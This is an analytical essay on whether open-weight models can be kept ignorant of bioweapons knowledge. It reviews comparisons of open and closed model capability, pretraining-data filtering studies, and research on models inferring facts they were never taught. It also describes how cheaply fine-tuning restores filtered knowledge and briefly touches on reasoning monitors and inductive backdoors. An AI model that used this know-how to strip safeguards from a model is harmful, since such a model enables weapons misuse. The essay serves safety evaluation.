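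Users wouldn't need to alter many open models to get answers to dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 high-risk biology requests. In Reflection's comparison of thirteen open models, Beam refused 64.6% of these requests, and ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or fewer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models know less than closed ones, their lag in overall ability suggests how long that gap might last. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI (2026) had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The lag was only about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

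CAISI arrives at such figures by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. A model succeeds half the time on a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. The lag is the time since a leading closed model had about the same θ. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the tasks came from cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, all weighted equally. A single θ for all five areas can't show that a model is unusually strong or weak in one of them, and none of the tests covered dangerous biology.

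Other estimates cover only cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It warns that these results allow no inferences about other capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no figure in months for Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

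How far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability or cyber skills doesn't show how far they lag in biology. Even SecureBio, a biology organisation, can blur this distinction. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, its paper, says closed models are only about four months ahead, and argues that their safeguards therefore offer little practical security when capable open models are freely available. That figure matches an Epoch AI estimate cited in *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the same test, but Epoch based its estimate on an index of general capability.

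Kimi K3 shows that a model's lag in one field can be a misleading guide to its lag in another. It was well behind on cyberattacks, yet it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test only about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the weak cyber results. A US official has accused K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of training it on outputs from Anthropic's models, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. If this is right, K3's lag on cyberattacks reflects what Anthropic blocks rather than K3's general capability.

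The lag of open models differs between biology tests. On World Class Biology, none of the thirteen open models had matched GPT-5.5 by November 2026, seven months after SecureBio tested it. None had matched it on the pathogen test either, though Beam came within four points. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 suggests that open models were at most five months behind on dual-use abilities in April. Cai reports that trends in other fields seem to resemble those in biology, so a general lag is a reasonable first guess when there is no better evidence. It would have overestimated the lag on the molecular biology test and probably underestimated it on World Class Biology.

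### What "locally run" covers

Open-weight models differ enormously in size, though people who say that a local model lacks dangerous knowledge are often thinking of one that runs on a laptop. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Forkast, about 3,000 times as many as the smallest K2-Horizon model.

A model's size determines what hardware can run it. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. The 0.9-billion-parameter model needs less than half a gigabyte and would fit on a phone. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for any one piece of text. This saves computation but hardly any memory, since a different piece of text may need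 different parameters.

Most people don't own the hardware needed to run the largest models, but they can rent it. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with H200 and newer chips. A model's developer can't monitor a rented server or a laptop, although the cloud company could in principle check who its customers are.

A model's size also limits how many facts it can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024, from experiments with invented biographies, that a language model can hold about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That would be around 0.2 gigabytes for the smallest K2-Horizon model and 700 gigabytes for Kimi K3. Each fact had to appear about a thousand times in training for the model to reach this capacity. With a hundred appearances, the model stored about half as much.

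A few pages of instructions amount to tens of thousands of bits, so even the smallest current model could hold a particular document. Small models hold fewer facts overall, and they are likely to lose rare details first, because their limited capacity goes mostly to facts that appear constantly in training. This is the best argument for finding a model's small size reassuring, since a small model may well have been trained on an obscure technical paper and retained almost nothing from it.

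Even a model small enough to fit on a personal computer can score above the expert reference of 31% on the pathogen test. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is that small, was one of the thirteen models in Reflection's comparison, all of which scored at least 48.3%.

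## Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to make premise 1 true by filtering the training data. Since nobody can read the whole corpus, software has to choose which documents to remove. It will miss some dangerous documents and discard many harmless ones. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to train the model on the kind of material the filter removed.

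### How Deep Ignorance filtered its corpus

The main public test of filtering on a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, for which EleutherAI trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered, so the unfiltered model shows what the others would have known without filtering. With an ordinary open model, nobody can say what it would have known if its developer had used a different corpus.

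The first of the filter's two stages uses a list of keywords. EleutherAI started with about 15,000 biology papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of worrying material, and used a language model to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then compared these papers with general biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the worrying papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. Searching for words takes very little compute, and this step cleared almost 92% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus.

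The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that EleutherAI trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to be hazardous. It checks only the documents that the keyword list has flagged. EleutherAI set it to remove any document that it rated as having more than roughly a 1% chance of being hazardous. Even running both stages on the whole corpus took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

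The strongest version of the filter removes every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus. A weaker version filters the main corpus the same way but uses the classifier in the last part of training, when the model learns from a smaller and more scientific set of texts. There it removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with 9.36% for the keyword list alone. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the total amount of training text.

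### What the filtered models knew

EleutherAI made two versions of the biology test from WMDP. For the multiple-choice version, it dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other version, the model received only the question. The testers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

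| Model | Biology, options not shown | Biology, multiple choice | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 24.4% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 26.8% | 34.0% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing without the answer options, but scored about ten points above chance with them. EleutherAI suspects that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because dropping the 405 most guessable questions had already lowered every model's score, though some real knowledge may have survived the filtering as well. EleutherAI ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored low because the filter had removed too many exam-style texts for them to be used to the format. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about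 two points.

Filtering made little difference to the average score on the four general tests, which cover school and university subjects, physical common sense and reading comprehension. But the unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable to begin with. It scored only 11 points above chance without the answer options, while popular open models of similar size scored up to 50% on the same questions. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of biology out of a model with limited knowledge, but not how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise know much more.

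To test resistance to tampering, EleutherAI trained the filtered models twice through the full set of 24,453 worrying papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest attack of this kind in the earlier studies it reviewed ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This is the basis for calling filtering the most durable safeguard available for open weights.

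### What a filter misses and what it wastes

Recall and precision measure a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

Suppose that a corpus holds 100 million documents, of which 20,000 are hazardous. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A filter with 95% recall catches 19,000 of them and lets 1,000 through. If it also flags 2% of the harmless documents by mistake, the developer loses about 2 million of those, or about 105 for every hazardous document caught. A stricter filter with 99% recall would let only 200 hazardous documents through, but it might flag 8% of the harmless ones. The developer would then lose about 6 million more harmless documents to catch 800 more hazardous ones.

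The experiments with invented biographies suggest that a fact has to appear many times in the training data before a model stores it reliably. If 1,000 documents survive filtering, the model would probably retain their content if they were all copies of one page, but might retain little if each covered a different subject. A filter is also likely to miss some kinds of document more often than others. EleutherAI's labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, and it worried that the classifier would overlook the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. It therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training data.

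Casper and colleagues point out further difficulties. Text on the internet comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter was poor, and then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

In EleutherAI's own tests, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of between 44% and 58%. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, surely a far higher share than in the corpus, so these figures are a poor guide to the list's precision on the real training data. A better estimate comes from another version of the filter, which removed a document only if the list flagged it and the classifier rated it more likely than not to be hazardous. This version removed just 0.94% of the main corpus. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the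 documents removed by the strong filter were harmless, which is around 30 million documents.

Losing millions of sound biology papers did little damage on the general tests, though it might matter more to a developer that is running short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that select for quality, not safety, when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited data. With enough computation, using no filter worked best, and models even benefited from documents whose words were in random order. If poor text is worth keeping under those conditions, the biology papers should be too.

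### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Companies that filter their training data rarely publish the details. EleutherAI found several that mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none that explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Anthropic has disclosed more than most, and its paper *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compares several ways of building one.

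Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a Claude model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, performed best on these. Running it over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they had it double-check the documents that a much smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained with no filter, even though the double-checking should have improved the filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents that Claude wrote. A classifier's score on test documents can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter, which a developer can find out only by training a model.

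The small classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model exceeded chance. The effect is small, and the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. The questions came from WMDP, which has none on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the filter's effect on those subjects is unknown. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

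### Which subjects a filter can remove

Filtering has failed in some other settings. When developers removed toxic text to make models less toxic, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. EleutherAI argues that this happens because a model can pick up tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text. Scientific knowledge, by contrast, consists of precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. If this is right, weapons information is one of the better candidates for filtering.

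Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and add that the breadth of the filtering matters. In the studies they review, removing a whole field of science or engineering produced a durable safeguard, but removing a niche scientific topic did not. They also cite OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss, which had little effect. A developer may therefore have to remove much of a field, not only the few pages that look like instructions. The model would then know less about the medicine, farming and public health that depend on that field, making it less useful to people who want open models for scientific work.

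### Filtering words instead of documents

One way to reduce this drawback is to remove less of each document. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English text, but it also learned some basic French from occasional phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, take this as a sign that a model can learn from short passages inside documents on other subjects. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep these passages or discard the whole document.

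Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of whole documents, and they tried masking and removal. With masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context, but the training algorithm ignores the model's errors in predicting them, so it never adjusts the weights to predict them better. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Token filtering could take a mention of food poisoning out of an article on hydroponic farming and keep the rest.

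The researchers' largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability even without filtering, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They wanted a model that knew no medicine but still knew biology, the most closely related subject. At 521 million parameters, removing individual tokens from the training data reduced the model's medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, while reducing its knowledge of biology less.

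Their headline result is a "compute slowdown" of 7,000 times. To calculate it, they take the filtered model's loss on medical text, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. They then work out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model that had one seven-thousandth of the training. Token removal produced this slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters, while document filtering produced one of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. In written answers to common health questions, one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

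The slowdown measures how little medicine a model learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine afterwards. The results for later teaching are much less dramatic. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as one protected by RMU, the unlearning method that other researchers quickly reversed in their tests. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

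A filtered model might also be harder to control, since it has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think that the token-removal model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It would probably struggle to treat two forbidden subjects differently, because both would be unfamiliar.

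Filtering tokens depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but the model loses some of its other knowledge. Rathi and Radford's labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the most capable model has no better model to do the labelling, so it can't count on labels of the same quality.

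### Removable modules

A company may want one version of a model with virology knowledge for approved laboratories and another without it for public release. With filtering, it has to train each version separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all the versions from a single training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

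GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to each layer of the model, alongside a large shared block. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the shared block and whichever modules are switched on. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is on, and the training algorithm always adjusts that module's weights but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the text is on a general subject, the algorithm adjusts the shared weights and mostly leaves the modules off. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects in the virology module, which the developer can later delete.

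Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, a ratio that works like the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A score of 1 on a subject means the model is as good as an ordinary one, and a score near 0 means it has learned almost nothing. GRAM came close to matching a set of five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute.

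GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, so the filter let unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. The filtered models then scored 0.85 on the subjects they were not supposed to know, while GRAM scored 0.60. This is probably because once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. Labels are never complete in practice, so this is useful, but a model with 60% of the normal training in a subject still knows a fair amount about it.

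Before an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. Roland and colleagues suggest this use, but they tested tampering only lightly. They fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, compared with EleutherAI's 305 million, and they expect more data would bring back part of the knowledge. They also didn't check whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. As with unlearning, a developer who uses GRAM can't claim that premise 1 is true, and some updates from the dangerous texts reach the published weights.

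### Training against the removed material

Besides filtering, EleutherAI tried teaching its models false information. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the worrying papers to be full of errors, then mixed them into the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it raised the models' scores on some tests. EleutherAI suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that randomly scattered errors don't produce a coherent false belief.

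Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a more direct approach in *DETER*, also using medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of their corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to get back to the unfiltered model's loss. At about 1 billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the one trained with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the advantage was only threefold. The extra steps also left the larger model with slightly less knowledge of biology than filtering alone did.

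The result for filtering alone, a hundred thousand tokens, is surprisingly low. That is about the length of a novel, and EleutherAI's filtered models were still resisting after thousands of times as much. The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and it can get much of the way there by learning their vocabulary and style. EleutherAI tested whether a model could answer questions, which requires particular facts. The studies also differed in model size and subject. No single number describes how durable filtering is, so a developer who quotes one should say what the attacker had to achieve.

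Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested eventually failed, and that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

### Larger models

Premise 5 is that the reassurance will stay true as models improve, so the effect of model size on filtering matters a great deal. So far, filtering has worked better on larger models, even though they might be expected to need less exposure to a subject and so to learn more from whatever slips through. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew with each increase in size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion, for both filtering and GRAM, although they trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion.

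Roland and colleagues offer an explanation. A small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text, so it loses little when a filter removes one subject. A larger model has already learned those patterns and gets more of its further improvement from facts about particular subjects, so it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size when those facts are missing.

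This comparison can mislead because unfiltered models also improve with size. A large filtered model may know more about a dangerous subject than a small filtered one, even if it is further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

No one has shown that the trend continues at the size of today's leading open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. If they do, developers will have to discard more harmless text with each new generation of models.

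### Protein models and the price of recovery

Biologists also use models trained on biological sequences instead of human language. A protein language model learns from chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. It can estimate, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, which works on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The developers of ESM3 left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. That made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

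Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes that had been filtered out of its training data, and improved some of its abilities with viruses. Nobody could say how much of the filter's effect they had undone, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

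Filtering had more effect on the larger models here too. One test measures the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. With all viral proteins filtered out of the training data, it rose by only 0.071, about 36% as much. For other proteins, the gain with filtering was 99% of the gain without it. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, so the effect varied a lot between families.

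The filter could also be narrow. For the model with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the data. The broadest filter took out 4.8%, more than 40 times as much, but the increase in the model's errors on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some virus families and left others in, the models got worse mostly on the families that had been removed. These models needed examples of a family to do well on it and could infer little from related families. That fits premise 2, though models of this kind only learn patterns in sequences and can't reason in words.

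Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. At 3 billion parameters, full recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent. The retrained models got slightly worse at other proteins, but they lost far less than they gained.

The cost of restoring a model rose with its size. By the same calculation, the model with 650 million parameters would cost about $15. Larger models learned faster from each batch of new data, but not by enough to make up for the wider gap they had to close. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

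They also estimated the price of undoing EleutherAI's filter, treating the whole run of 305 million tokens as the amount needed for recovery. They put one such run at close to ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50. A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 13 billion billion operations

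At the 34% efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume elsewhere, a chip of this type would need about ten hours for that, compared with the roughly 15,600 chip-hours EleutherAI originally spent training each model. By the same arithmetic, retraining a model ten times as large on the same text would cost about $500. The larger model might also need more text, as the larger protein models did, but the price would have to rise enormously to stop a determined group.

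### Whether data and skill are the real barrier

EleutherAI accepts that computation is not much of an obstacle, since 300 million tokens is not a very large amount and anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. It defends filtering on the grounds that the attacker also needs a large set of good documents on the dangerous subject. It notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and thinks a suitable training set might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert input. It also thinks genuinely dangerous documents would be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in its experiment. Maiwald and colleagues agree that their $50 figure assumes the attacker already has suitable data, and add that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

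A person who needs a chatbot to explain basic laboratory work is unlikely to be able to collect thousands of relevant papers, pick out the good ones and train a filtered model on them. In that person's hands, a filtered model is much safer than one that has only been trained to refuse.

The reply is weaker against a group with some expertise. The $200,000 paid for test questions as well as documents, and the papers used in EleutherAI's attack came from PubMed, a public database. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding data from their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are also public. As with removing refusals, only one skilled person has to retrain the model and share it. EleutherAI released its models but held back the documents it had filtered out, seemingly because of a similar worry about the data. An attacker who has the right papers may not need to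 retrain anything, because EleutherAI's filtered models could use information placed in their prompts.

The strength of the data barrier also depends on how much is published about a subject. A filter for web text removes only material that was on the web, so if there was a lot of it, an attacker can collect it again. If there was very little, the attacker will struggle to find enough to retrain a model, but an unfiltered model would not have learned much from it either. Filtering therefore helps most between these extremes, where the material is public but so scattered that gathering it takes expertise.

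## Whether a model can work out what it was never taught

Premise 2 of the reassurance is that a model can state only what its training taught it or what follows closely from that. Filtering can keep documents out of a model's training data, but this protects people only if the model can't get the same information another way.

People often simplify the premise to say that a model can only infer from what it was taught. This is true in the sense that a model has only its training and its prompt to go on, but a chemist is likewise limited to what she has read, heard and observed. The premise is reassuring only if a model's inferences stay close to its training texts, and some kinds of inference go much further than others.

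### Recalling, combining, inferring and discovering

A model recalls a text when it repeats something from its training data. It can probably recite a ginger biscuit recipe that appears on hundreds of web pages, but it can't recite one that wasn't in its training data. Premise 2 is true of recall, which LeCun described when he said that models regurgitate public data.

A model combines known facts when it answers a question using facts it learned separately. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to know that she was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. It learned both facts in training, but probably no page in the training data put them together.

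Readers can sometimes infer a fact from hints scattered across many documents, even if none of them states it. For example, one customer writes that a bakery's biscuits are unusually dark, another that they stay soft for a week, and a third that they taste faintly bitter. Someone who reads all three reviews might conclude that the recipe uses treacle.

Discovery means finding a result that nobody has reached before, or at least nobody whose work the model has seen, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a better way to bake a biscuit. Someone who wants weapons guidance doesn't need a discovery in the strict sense. Governments have already built such weapons, so the model would only have to rediscover what others have found.

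### Combining separately learned facts

A model that answers the Taylor Swift question correctly may have remembered the answer from a page that contained it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people. One statement might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

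The researchers used 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243. All four models had learned the individual facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

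The failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B scored above chance without writing out intermediate steps when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when one of the facts came from pretraining. In that test, the model was taught that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time. It recalled the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

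Balesni and colleagues suggest an explanation. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns the first fact, but it needs "Hay" as an input to use the second, and the internal form that suits one role may not suit the other. Writing the steps down solves this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input.

Later models need the written steps less. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain real facts, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. He chose the questions so that neither guessing nor memorized answers would help much. The models had to answer immediately, except that the two newer ones in the table first counted to 300, which gave them more computation but no room to write out reasoning.

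| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models are not always better.

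These scores contradict at least one forecast. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which the mathematician Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. (Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead.) Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time after counting to 300. Gao's easier question asked only for the sum of an atomic number and Euler's age at death, and Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

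For weapons guidance, the failures without written steps hardly matter, because someone running a model at home has no reason to stop it from writing out its reasoning. The failures are of interest to researchers who hope to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. With written steps, even the small models of 2024 combined new facts well. Premise 2 is false for this kind of inference unless "follows closely" covers any conclusion a model can reach by combining facts, in which case the premise rules out very little.

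A defender can reply that a real procedure has many steps, not two or three, and that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

probability that all k steps are right = p^k

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step procedure without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. The real numbers would differ, since a model can check its own work and one mistake can cause others. But this reply still gives premise 5 little support, because a small gain in reliability per step can turn a procedure that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

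### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who filters every statement of a dangerous fact out of a corpus but leaves indirect evidence of it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory work. They asked whether a model could piece such evidence together during training, without writing out any reasoning.

In their best-known task, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and hidden ones, which the model had to identify and which had names such as "City 50337". A distance from Sydney puts the hidden city on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance picks out one of them. No single document therefore gave the answer. They used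 only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

Researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked directly which city "City 50337" was, the models named the right one (Paris) 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked what people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

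Another task used biased coins. The training data consisted of individual coin flips, and the model had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. One flip says almost nothing about this. The share of heads in n flips typically differs from the true share p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 0.75 and 122 flips, the standard error is about 0.04. The halfway point between the two coins' probabilities is 0.05 from each, so an ideal observer who has seen 122 flips will pick the right coin about 90% of the time, and less often with fewer flips. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models from the probabilities they assigned to the two options.

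After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 could often write down a simple rule such as "add 14", but it struggled with rules that both multiplied and added. It did only slightly better than the baseline when it had to apply one inferred function after another. In a harder version, where the data came from two unnamed functions mixed together, it identified the functions poorly, though still better than chance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

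Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex inferences. Their training data also made inference unusually easy, since it consisted only of thousands of documents about the same few hidden facts. In real pretraining data, hints about a dangerous procedure would be rarer and scattered among trillions of unrelated words. However, the researchers added that the variety of that data might make such inference easier.

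Treutlein and colleagues also did not test the route that a modern model would most likely take, which is to recall the pieces when someone asks and put them together in writing, rather than draw the conclusion during training. For comparison, they put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, and the model did worse than after fine-tuning. But they did not let it write out its reasoning, so this result is a poor guide to models that reason at length.

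Later studies found more examples of models drawing conclusions that no training document stated. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots and then showed them sample replies. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had written them, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes some models that were trained only to pick the riskier of two options and could then report that they were risk-takers. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could infer a person's identity from 90 individually harmless facts, and warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such inferences.

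Evans is an author of several of these studies, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Others have since reported similar effects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model then took the same side on subjects far from economics. Training on answers to questions about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

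Most of these later studies concern a character, an attitude or an identity, which a model can pick up from many small cues. A technical procedure is different because a vague impression of it is useless. None of the studies shows a model inferring a long procedure from hints in its training data, but they do show that a model can state a fact that appears in none of its training documents.

In an older and more natural example, GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English pages, as Rathi and Radford recount.

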